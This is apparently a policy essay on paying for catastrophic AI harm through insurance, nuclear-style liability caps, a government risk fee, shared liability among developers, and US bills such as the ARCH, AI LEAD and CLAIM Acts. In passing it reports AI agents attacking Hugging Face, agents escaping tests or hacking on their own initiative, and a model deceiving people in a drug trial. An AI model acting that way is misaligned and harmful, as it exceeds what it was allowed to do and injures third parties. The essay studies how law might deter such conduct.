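- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources. This is quick, but it is hard to pick events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
- Total losses from AI across the industry pass a set level. Nobody has to prove whose model was responsible, but each developer has less reason to be careful.

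They suggest a combination in which a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to pay it out.

The trigger also affects which causes of harm the bond covers. A trigger based on what an AI does on its own would cover harm caused by a runaway agent but not harm caused by a criminal using an obedient model. One based on court awards would have all the same gaps as liability law. One based on total losses would depend least on the cause of harm, but it would also give an individual developer the least reason to be careful.

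Investors may not want the bonds, because a catastrophe large enough to trigger them would probably also cause AI shares to crash. Many investors would then lose money on both, though they could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. Reti and Weil reply that if nobody buys the bonds at a plausible price, the risk may be higher than developers and regulators have assumed.

### What insurers sell today

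Most American business policies predate generative AI and cover it by default because they don't mention it. But more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses from future policies, according to CSIS, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley, though AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

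A few specialists are starting to insure against AI failures. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay when a model performs worse than the insurer and client agreed. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover for failures such as invented answers, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. These products are mainly for businesses that build or use AI tools. Among frontier developers, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

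Insurers have good reasons to hold back from covering AI. They normally rely on their clients having accidents at different times, but thousands of companies now use the same few models, and a single fault could hurt all of them at once. Insurers also have little idea what a typical claim will cost. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* adds that without independent evaluations of the models, underwriters are basing prices on uncertainty rather than on known risk.

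The $20 billion of cover in Ramakrishnan's example is 400 times the maximum that AIUC sells. If Congress required $20 billion now, no frontier developer could comply, and the law would amount to a ban. If it required the $300 million that OpenAI is said to have, the advanced regime would save the $5 billion developer only $1.5 million more than it would without insurance.

CSIS's main concern is that businesses will stop using AI if they can't insure it. It wants the government to license independent verifiers so that insurers can find out what they are covering. Weil's objection would be weaker if insurers rather than developers chose and paid those verifiers.

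### What the policies leave out

The insurance that does exist depends more on the cause of harm than liability does. Trout considers it almost certain that current policies exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A court could hold a developer liable for a blackout whether a foreign army, a criminal or a runaway agent caused it, and the cause would matter only in deciding whether the developer was at fault. An insurer might refuse to pay in all three cases because power grids are critical infrastructure. Without that exclusion, it could still refuse to pay for the army's attack under the war exclusion.

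War exclusions therefore weaken the incentive to prevent one kind of misuse, attacks by governments. A developer's liability policy may still cover its share of the blame when a customer commits an ordinary crime, though the developer can't insure itself against the consequences of its own deliberate attack. However, Trout warns that insurers find criminal harm harder to reduce than accidents, because criminals change their methods.

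Other exclusions could mainly remove cover for harm from loss of control. In July 2026, the company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Existing cyber policies may have a similar gap, because some limit their cover according to who the "user" was. If "user" means an employee or a contractor, these policies may not cover what a rogue agent does.

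Exclusions can have a large effect on safety. Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer has its $20 billion policy, but the policy excludes war. A $40 million safeguard that cuts the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point saves the developer an expected $125 million if the policy covers that catastrophe, but only $25 million if it doesn't. The developer would buy the safeguard against runaway agents and reject an equally effective one against a foreign army. Without insurance it would reject both, so a policy with exclusions is less neutral between causes of harm than liability alone but still leads to more safety.

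A legislature could forbid insurers from excluding certain causes. Trout would do this for infrastructure failures and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, but does not mention war. Each cause the law adds makes the policy more cause-neutral but riskier to sell, and Trout already expects few or no insurers to sell coverage above $500 million.

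## Paying for losses above the insurance limit

Insurers will probably sell a frontier developer no more than about $500 million of cover. American nuclear power sites have to carry that much, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every other large reactor in the country help to pay. Three proposals for AI are meant to deal similarly with disasters that one company and its insurer could not pay for.

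### How nuclear operators share the bill

In the 1950s, insurers would cover a nuclear accident for at most $60 million, and electricity companies did not want to enter a business in which one accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to reassure them and to ensure victims could collect compensation. The government originally promised $500 million on top of the insurance and limited the industry's liability to the total of $560 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the federal nuclear regulator.

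Since 1975, Congress has moved the burden onto the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. After an accident, the money comes from these sources in turn:

1. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million. A single pool of insurers sells all of this cover, at an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.
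2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share any further damages, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are known as retrospective premiums, because the owners pay nothing until an accident happens. They would raise about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, the owners pay up to another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress decides whether to provide more.

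The owners' liability ends after the third step. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts this cap at about $16.3 billion per accident. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait nearly seven years for the full amount.

The law sets a goal of full and prompt compensation, but Congress has not promised to pay the rest, and the law does not say where the money would come from. The original federal guarantee shrank as the industry's contributions grew. For large reactors it effectively ended in November 1982, when the 80th was licensed.

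The Act also makes claims easier to bring. The operator's cover extends to the companies that designed, supplied and maintained the plant, so a victim can claim directly from the operator. After a severe release of radiation, the victim has to prove an injury, its cost and a link to the radioactive material, but not that anyone was at fault. Victims can claim for accidents caused by theft or sabotage.

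### A safety record or a subsidy?

The largest claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in total, including $29 million of expenses, and the last litigation ended in 2003. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the insurers paid about $522 million for 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018. No accident has cost enough to require payments from the other reactor owners, so their commitment to pay, which makes up most of the $16.3 billion, is untested.

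It may also be too small. Plant owners' worst-case estimates of the economic damage outside their sites range from about $6 billion to $57 billion, and the highest is about $40 billion above the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents and the premiums that would go with it. Supporters answer that victims get a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that the system has even earned the government a modest net revenue. But the absence of a disaster so far is a poor measure of a subsidy against rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an accident that exceeds the cap by $40 billion is 1 in 1,000 each year. The cap is then worth $40 million a year to the industry, even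 in years when nothing happens. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth only $400,000. (Both probabilities are invented.)

The evidence on safety is mostly about inspections. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, credits the insurers' engineers and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-policing body, with improving safety. The operators' own mutual insurer requires its members to join the institute. When managers at one company ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Observers have found the institute very effective. But a federal agency also licenses and inspects every reactor, so nobody can say how much of the industry's safety is due to insurance.

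The prices probably do little to encourage care. A premium of $1.1 million is about 0.2% of the cover it buys, while insurers would probably charge an AI developer 6–10% of its cover. Retrospective premiums do not reward care, since an owner pays the same amount per reactor whether the accident is at its own plant or across the country. They do give each owner a reason to worry about everyone else's plants, and Trout cites a book about the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*.

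### A nuclear model for AI

Trout would apply similar rules to what he terms "Critical AI Occurrences", events that "cause or easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of weapon or the target, such as critical infrastructure. For harm from such an event, the developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be:

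- strict, so victims would not have to prove that it was careless
- exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not its suppliers or customers
- limited, so it would owe nothing above a fixed amount

The words "easily could have caused" bring near misses into the scheme, but the developer would be liable only for the harm a near miss did, not for the catastrophe it might have become. In the drug trial, the patients would receive their $10 million without having to prove carelessness, but the developer would not owe the additional $2 billion it would owe under Weil's approach. It would pay for the wider danger only through its next insurance premium.

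The wording could also lead to disputes over how close an accident came to being a catastrophe. If a hospital's AI agent injures patients, the hospital is immune from suit if the accident could easily have been a catastrophe, but not otherwise. The hospital's lawyers would therefore argue that it could have been, and the developer's lawyers might argue that this was impossible. A list of specific events would be easier to apply, but it would miss any that nobody had thought of.

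Trout has several reasons for limiting liability. Premiums for unlimited cover would be prohibitive. A company's liability is already limited in practice by what it owns, so a cap well above that amount, with compulsory insurance, would make developers pay more than they do now. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would just reduce their activity. AI may also benefit many people who never pay for it, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable.

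These arguments were stronger in 2024, when the leading startups were much poorer. If investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, its owners have far more than $200 billion to lose, so a cap at that level would weaken their incentive to avoid a larger disaster. Alphabet's owners already had far more than the cap to lose when Trout wrote. It is also sometimes good for developers to do less. A developer that cannot make a release safe enough ought to hold it back, and a cap makes that less likely. Insurers would probably sell a developer no more than about $500 million of cover, so the developer or somebody else would have to be able to pay nearly all of the $200 billion.

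Exclusive liability is meant to make better use of the available insurance. Suppose the same insurer covers a developer, the cloud company that runs its model and a customer that uses it. If victims can sue all three, one accident can lead to claims on three policies, and the insurer will offer less cover on each. If they can sue only the developer, the insurer can commit more money to a single policy and spend less on lawyers. Trout also thinks the developer can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially as models become more autonomous and customers understand them less.

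The disadvantage is that a customer who carelessly connects an agent to a power grid would owe the victims nothing. Trout and colleagues note that under most such schemes, the party that pays can still try to recover money from others responsible. That would give customers some reason to be careful again, but would also bring back some of the lawsuits and overlapping claims.

### The government as insurer of last resort

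For disasters that no insurer could cover, Trout proposes that the federal government insure developers directly. Joining would be mandatory for any company training a model above a certain level of effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the training methods are. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, before any harm occurred.

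The fee is the expected harm, as in Weil's formula, but a survey replaces the jury. A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be. Every year, it would ask independent experts and the developers how likely a model of a given size was to cause each type within a certain time. The answers would set the fees until the next survey.

Developers know the most about their models but would like to pay less, so Trout needs a way to get honest answers. He chooses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004. It pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a particular disaster is above 1 in 10,000, and also asks each person to predict what percentage of the others will say yes. If 40% say yes but the average prediction was 20%, the people who said yes earn a bonus. People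 tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so someone who believes the risk is high will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and will expect to earn the most by saying it.

This works only if people expect most others to be honest. Trout would therefore include far more independent experts than developers, fine developers heavily for colluding, and reward whistleblowers. The agency could also pay bonuses large enough to outweigh the saving from a lower fee, or ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. With the second method, a developer could no longer lower its own fee by lying, but it could still raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating.

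A harder problem is that the answers are never checked against what happens. The method can draw out what experts privately believe, but the results will leave out any danger that all the experts overlook. Experts on human extinction don't find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day, and an average of their honest guesses could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The fee also has to reward safety. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its owner no reason to run it more carefully. A fee based on effective compute has much the same defect. Two developers that train equally large models owe the same fee, even if only one of them pays for good containment. If the careful developer persuaded the experts that large models had become safer, its competitor's fee would fall too. Trout mentions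 individualised fees, which would solve this if the experts were surveyed about each company's safeguards. The experts would then need to know what those safeguards were, and a fee charged at training would still come too early to reflect whether the company later published the model's weights or let someone steal them.

Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, through a system called quadratic financing. Developers would give money to the projects they found most useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. To set a project's total funding, the formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, including $12 million from the government. The government's contribution makes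 up for each developer's tendency to ignore the benefit to the others. But a single developer would have an incentive to split its $4 million among itself and three friends to get the same $12 million, so the government would have to check for fraud.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a political objection to state-backed compensation in general, warning that it could leave the public with the losses and the companies with the profits. Terrorism insurance is a fair example of the danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded aircraft and halted building projects, and the government agreed to share future losses. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made companies less careful.

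Trout replies that the public is already exposed. No government could credibly refuse to help the victims of a huge disaster, or to rescue a critical industry, so developers already have, in effect, a free guarantee. Charging for it would be an improvement. By the same reasoning, a backstop without a good fee could be worse than none. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI in stages, after collecting data on losses, and points out that it would cost nothing if the insurance market did not need it. But a free guarantee can make companies careless even if the government never pays out.

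If AI caused human extinction, the government could not pay compensation and nobody would be left to receive it. The fee would still affect the developer's decision because it is due beforehand, so in this case it acts as a tax on risk. For a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, the fee would be $80 billion, which Anthropic could pay once but not for every new model. Most other developers could not afford to train the model.

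### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) makes the third proposal. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might use their computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from the state associations that collect money from the remaining insurers to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails.

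The effect on incentives could be large. Ramakrishnan's developer has $5 billion and might do $200 billion of harm. Suppose four rivals had to split the other $195 billion equally, at about $49 billion each. On its own, the developer won't spend another $40 million on the advanced safety regime. But by cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5%, that regime would reduce each rival's expected payment by about $244 million. Any one of them would gain by paying the full $40 million itself. Even the comprehensive regime, which costs a further $150 million, would save each rival $195 million.

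In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects rivals in this position to share safety tools, agree on common practices and demand outside audits, and suggests they might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done with their competitors. A company that gave away a good method of controlling models would reduce its own expected bill, whereas under ordinary liability it would mostly help its competitors.

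There are three ways this could go wrong.

Free-riding is the most obvious problem, because each rival would like another to pay for the inspections and safeguards. In the example, with four rivals, each would buy the comprehensive regime alone if it had to. With nine, each would save only about $87 million from an improvement that costs $150 million, so at least two would have to share the cost. It helps that the frontier has few developers, but they would also need the right to inspect each other, and a company competing for customers will not readily show a competitor its training methods.

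The developer that causes the disaster might free-ride too, taking more risk because others will pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to make that developer pay all it can before the others pay anything. It would then be no more careless than it is today, when victims bear the losses it can't pay. Friedman hesitates to require this, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough or transfer its staff and assets to someone less scrupulous. One alternative is to make the other developers pay for losses above a fixed threshold and treat their payments as a loan. That is riskier, because a company that expects to survive a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. The law would also have to stop a rich company from putting its AI laboratory in a poor subsidiary and leaving its competitors to pay.

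Collusion is another risk. Friedman would consider exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement to delay dangerous models could make everyone safer, but it could also keep prices up or shut out a small competitor that the others called unsafe. The companies might also cooperate in court. Each has a reason to expose a careless rival before an accident, but after one with large enough damages, each will save money if the rival wins its case. An engineer who knows about the carelessness may then find no company in the industry willing to listen.

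Finally, one disaster could ruin all the developers sharing liability. The nuclear scheme spreads the cost of an accident among 95 reactors, whose owners would mostly stay in business. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. If one company's model killed thousands of people, customers and investors might abandon the other two just as their payments fell due. Even if customers and investors stayed, five developers that could each pay $100 billion would cover only 5% of the roughly $10 trillion in losses from a million deaths. Shared liability replaces one company's assets with the industry's in the judgment-proof formula, but it gives developers no additional financial reason to prevent the part of a catastrophe that exceeds that larger limit.

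### Four ways to charge for a catastrophe

The proposals differ from Weil's near-miss damages mainly in who has to estimate the risk, and when.

| | Near-miss damages | Nuclear model | Government insurance | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer pays | After a smaller accident | Premiums every year, then damages up to the cap | Before each training run | After its own catastrophe or a rival's |
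| Who estimates the risk | A jury | Insurers | Experts and developers in a survey | The developers themselves |
| If no warning comes | It pays nothing before the catastrophe | It still pays premiums | It still pays the fee | It still fears the bill, if courts survive |
| Whether the cause matters | Victims must first win an ordinary claim | It depends on the statute's definition and the policy's exclusions | It depends on which disasters the survey includes | The gaps in ordinary liability remain |

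The government fee deals best with a catastrophe that gives no warning, because developers would pay it every year. Insurance premiums are also due every year, but they reflect only what the insurer could lose, which is far less than the harm a catastrophe would do. The fee is also harder to avoid than punitive damages. A developer that suppresses near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe can escape most of its expected punitive damages, but it would not lower a correctly calculated fee. Because Congress would set the terms in advance and nobody would be punished, the fee should avoid most of the Supreme Court's objections to large punitive awards.

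Near-miss damages have the advantage of being based on an actual event. A jury in the drug trial would know how the model deceived people, while an expert answering a survey might know only how large the model was. The survey could still make some use of accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, the experts could have raised their estimates, which would have increased every developer's next fee. A country that adopted both systems would have to subtract the fee from any punitive damages, or the developer would pay twice for the same risk.

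None of the proposals is designed to depend on the cause of the harm. Strict liability for a list of catastrophes would cover a criminal's pathogen as well as a runaway agent's attack on the power grid, much as the nuclear scheme covers sabotage. This would close the gap that courts leave when they don't hold the maker of a dangerous product liable for a customer's crime. But if the statute defined a catastrophe by the type of technical failure, it might exclude harm from a model that correctly followed a terrorist's instructions. Shared residual liability wouldn't fill such a gap, because the developer's rivals owe nothing unless a court has first held the developer liable.

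The fee doesn't depend on lawsuits, so a developer pays for the risk of misuse even if no victim could have won a case against it. Whether this leads to better safeguards depends on how the agency calculates the fee. If the agency bases it only on computing power, a developer can't lower its fee by screening its customers or containing its agents.

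## What legislators have proposed

Most bills on AI liability would change who pays after harm has happened, and contain nothing like a fee or a nuclear-style pool. Five questions show how much incentive each would create:

- Does it matter whether the harm came from misuse, an accident or loss of control?
- Does the victim have to prove fault?
- How large must the harm be?
- Must the developer carry insurance?
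- Does a near miss cost the developer more than the harm it did?

### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The Act would classify the development, training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for all "catastrophic harm" their models cause. Because it covers training as well as release, it would apply to an agent that escapes from a test, a case that products liability probably would not cover.

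Harm is catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

These figures cover all the deaths, injuries and property damage that one developer's models cause within twelve months, even in separate incidents. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could therefore reach 100 deaths through scattered cases of bad advice. Ramakrishnan's diagnostic chatbot, which saves more patients than it kills, might reach that total every year. So the threshold protects small services from strict liability better than it protects popular ones.

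If a careful developer's models cause fewer than 100 deaths in a year, the families have to prove negligence and will probably lose. Once the total reaches 100, the developer owes damages for every death, including the first 99, or about $1 billion at $10 million a life.

The Act sets no minimum loss for critical infrastructure, so even a blackout that caused little financial loss could qualify. But the Act does not define "harm", so a court would have to decide whether businesses that lost a day's trade could claim. The July attack on Hugging Face fell far below the other thresholds. It would qualify only if a court treated a website that hosts AI models as critical infrastructure.

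#### Runaway agents and criminals

The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Strict liability already makes the developer's care irrelevant, so this clause mainly prevents a developer from claiming that the model's own decision, rather than the company's, caused the disaster.

The Act has no matching clause for misuse. The Future of Life Institute cites help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, so it evidently wants developers to pay for misuse too. But the Act requires that the model "caused" the harm, and a developer sued over a terrorist's pathogen would argue that the terrorist caused it. The Act also uses the common-law category of abnormally dangerous activities, from which courts have usually excluded dangers arising from improper use. Adding a sentence that rules out the defence that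 a user broke the law would bring the Act much closer to cause-neutral.

Under the Act's clause on open weights, a developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from that model or models derived from it. Because crime is a foreseeable use of a downloaded model, the Act covers misuse more clearly when a criminal runs the model on his own computer than when he uses the developer's website.

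A five-year limit is sensible if attackers prefer newer models, and it would give an insurer a fixed period to price. But the developer wouldn't have to buy insurance for that period. If the developer went bankrupt in the second year, victims of an attack in the third might have nobody to claim from.

#### Customers and insurers

The Act would exempt companies that host, resell or build on a model, as well as ordinary users and universities, unless they are affiliated with the developer. This resembles Trout's plan to make the developer the only defendant, but the exemption covers only claims under the Act. Victims could still sue a hospital or power company for negligence, so one accident could lead to claims on several insurance policies.

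The Act also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for this liability. The clause targets contracts that make a small business pay for a developer's mistakes. But liability insurers also indemnify and defend their clients, and the clause has no exception for them. A court would probably read one into it, given the Act's purpose. Until a court did, an insurer could argue that it owed nothing, and a developer would have a good excuse for not buying a policy.

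#### When the developer cannot pay

The Act requires no insurance. It assumes that frontier AI can do more harm than any victim, customer or insurer could absorb, but it doesn't explain how the developer is supposed to absorb it.

If courts treat the advanced safety regime as reasonable care, Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer adopts it under a negligence rule because it then owes nothing after a disaster. The ARCH Act would remove that protection. Victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have no reason to, because they could win without proving it. The developer would return to the basic regime, raising expected harm from $1 billion to $2 billion.

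This perverse result applies only to developers with between $4 billion and $8 billion to lose. Under either rule, poorer developers don't adopt the advanced regime and richer ones do. The Act would work better for a developer with more than $37.5 billion, because it would lead that developer to move up to the comprehensive regime and cut expected harm to $200 million. The Act therefore suits Google and Anthropic much better than it suits a startup with a dangerous model.

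The Act would not apply to some startups, because it covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, though each state could choose its own threshold. If dangerous models currently take that much computation to train, leaving developers with little money liable only for negligence may do little damage at first. It will do more as training becomes efficient enough to produce dangerous models below the threshold.

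If a developer couldn't pay its victims, they could sometimes collect from a richer one. All the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" would be jointly liable, so any of them might have to pay the full amount and then seek a share from the others. If one frontier developer adapted another's model and went bankrupt, the company that trained the original might owe all the damages. The chain includes models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer might therefore have to pay for harm caused by a competitor that copied its model in this way without permission, although it could argue that its contribution to the harm was too remote.

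#### Near misses under the Act

A near miss would usually fall below the thresholds. In Weil's drug trial, 100 patients are injured, a fifth of the number required. The patients would have to rely on existing law, and the developer would pay nothing extra for the danger their injuries revealed.

In one partial exception, a state's attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure was disrupted. If a runaway agent shut down part of a power grid for ten minutes and did little damage, the state could in principle ask for a penalty that reflects the damage the agent might have done, subject to the constitutional limits on fines. The Act contains no instruction for courts to calculate the penalty that way.

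The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a companion bill for smaller harms. The bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else had substantially altered the model. Claims would not require 100 deaths, but they would fall under products liability, where victims generally have to prove a defect.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill along similar lines in September 2025. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would let anyone harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court, however small the loss. A plaintiff could win by proving any one of four things:

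- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It carelessly failed to give adequate warnings.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- It sold or distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

The bill covers both main causes of harm. A system can be defective because it is dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", so a customer's criminal use doesn't automatically excuse the developer. The bill also treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so the developer can't disclaim responsibility for what a model learned by accident.

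Strict liability also works fairly well for open-weight models. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Every developer can anticipate that people will strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, so the exemption would not cover that change.

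The bill would also fill some of the gaps in negligence law by counting financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as harm. A business could claim for staff time spent repairing the damage from a break-in. Hugging Face might still have lost a case over the July attack, however. To prove a defective design, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that a reasonable alternative was available when the developer sold or distributed the system, and OpenAI had not sold or distributed the models that attacked Hugging Face.

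That requirement also weakens the bill against loss of control more generally. If nobody knows how to build a reliably obedient model, the plaintiff cannot point to a reasonable alternative, whereas a victim of misuse can more often point to a filter that a competitor already uses. The plaintiff in a loss-of-control case could still argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which requires no alternative, or ask the court to infer a defect because such accidents do not ordinarily happen without one. The strict liability ground may not avoid the problem, because the bill does not define a "defective condition" and courts might apply the same test.

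#### The customer as insurer

The AI LEAD Act does not require insurance, but it lets victims collect from the deployer, meaning whoever uses or operates the system, if the developer is insolvent or a court has no jurisdiction over it. The deployer owes as much as the developer would have owed. It can seek reimbursement from the developer, but won't recover much if the developer is insolvent.

Suppose a hospital uses a model from a startup with $100 million, and a defect in the model causes $300 million of harm. The startup would collapse, and the hospital could have to pay. A sensible hospital would ask about the startup's finances before signing, and might insist that the startup buy insurance. An American company that runs a foreign open-weight model would have a similar worry, because American courts might have no power over the developer.

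This would usefully make weak developers less attractive to customers, but it would put the risk on people who know much less about the model than its developer does. It would also fail for the largest harms, since hardly any hospital could pay billions of dollars, and for accidents in a developer's own laboratory, where there is no separate customer.

The Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act gives near misses no special treatment. Private plaintiffs could recover compensation and legal costs, but only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties. According to the sponsors' summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's site, the rules would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct. That would help people who have already been hurt, but it could not change how careful anyone was in the past. As of June 2026,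 AIP's page tracking the bill listed no action since its introduction.

### Bills about runaway agents

The attacks of summer 2026 prompted narrower bills. Targeted News Service reported that on October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Trahan presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue.

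Under the draft described in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer would owe damages even if it had taken reasonable care. This is the right remedy for an agent that nobody knew how to control, because a negligence suit would fail. Reports of the draft do not mention a minimum level of harm, compulsory insurance or an extra charge for near misses. The draft would therefore give a developer more reason to prevent harms when it could pay the damages, but would add little when the harm far exceeds the developer's assets.

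Whether the CLAIM Act is cause-neutral depends on how it handles harm that an agent causes on a criminal's orders. If developers pay only when the agent acts on its own initiative, the bill will give them more reason to contain their agents than to screen their customers. If they pay in both cases, the bill will face Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability for misuse makes useful services too expensive.

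Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law that requires intent and rules out claims over negligent software design. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, explains that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An agent's operator would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause such damage.

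This is a negligence rule, so a developer with good safeguards would not be liable even if its agent escaped. It covers only hacking, so it would not help the patients in the drug trial. But Hugging Face would have a claim without having to show physical injury, and reasonable safeguards against hacking could include both containing agents and refusing to help criminals.

The criminal penalties may matter more than the damages, because Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences, which could deter those whose companies have too little money to lose in a lawsuit. Prosecutors could also charge attempts, but attempt ordinarily requires intent, so the charge would seldom apply to a near miss caused by mere carelessness.

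### State bills for and against developers

Rhode Island considered strict liability before Congress did. Its Senate Bill 358 of 2025 would have made a developer liable when its model injured someone other than the user through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. This applied only if the user neither intended the conduct nor could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill would have covered an agent that hacked a bank to complete an innocent task, but not one that did so because a thief asked it to. A senate committee held the bill for further study, and it did not pass that year.

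Illinois considered a nearly opposite bill, SB 3444, which would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the thresholds as 100 people killed or seriously injured, property damage of $1 billion, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone developed with AI.

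These thresholds are close to the ARCH Act's, but they have the opposite effect. The ARCH Act would make even a careful developer pay for a catastrophe, while SB 3444 would let a careless one pay nothing if it was not reckless and had published its reports. That developer would still owe ordinary damages for an accident that killed 50 people, so SB 3444 would give developers more reason to prevent moderate harms than enormous ones. Companies that could not pay for an enormous harm already have this incentive, and the bill would extend it to companies that could.

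The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Other states have considered a milder protection, a safe harbour for companies that follow recognised risk management practices. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* contrasts these states with those that would make developers and deployers jointly liable. A safe harbour works like a negligence rule with the standard of care written in advance, so developers would know what was expected of them but would have little reason to do more.

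### A shield for misuse only

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a more selective safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI*. The government would license private bodies to certify frontier developers that chose to apply. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, but the developer would remain liable for other harm.

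There is a reasonable case for that distinction, because liability for misuse restricts useful services more than liability for runaway agents does. The certifier could also directly require safeguards against criminals, and might understand those safeguards better than a jury would.

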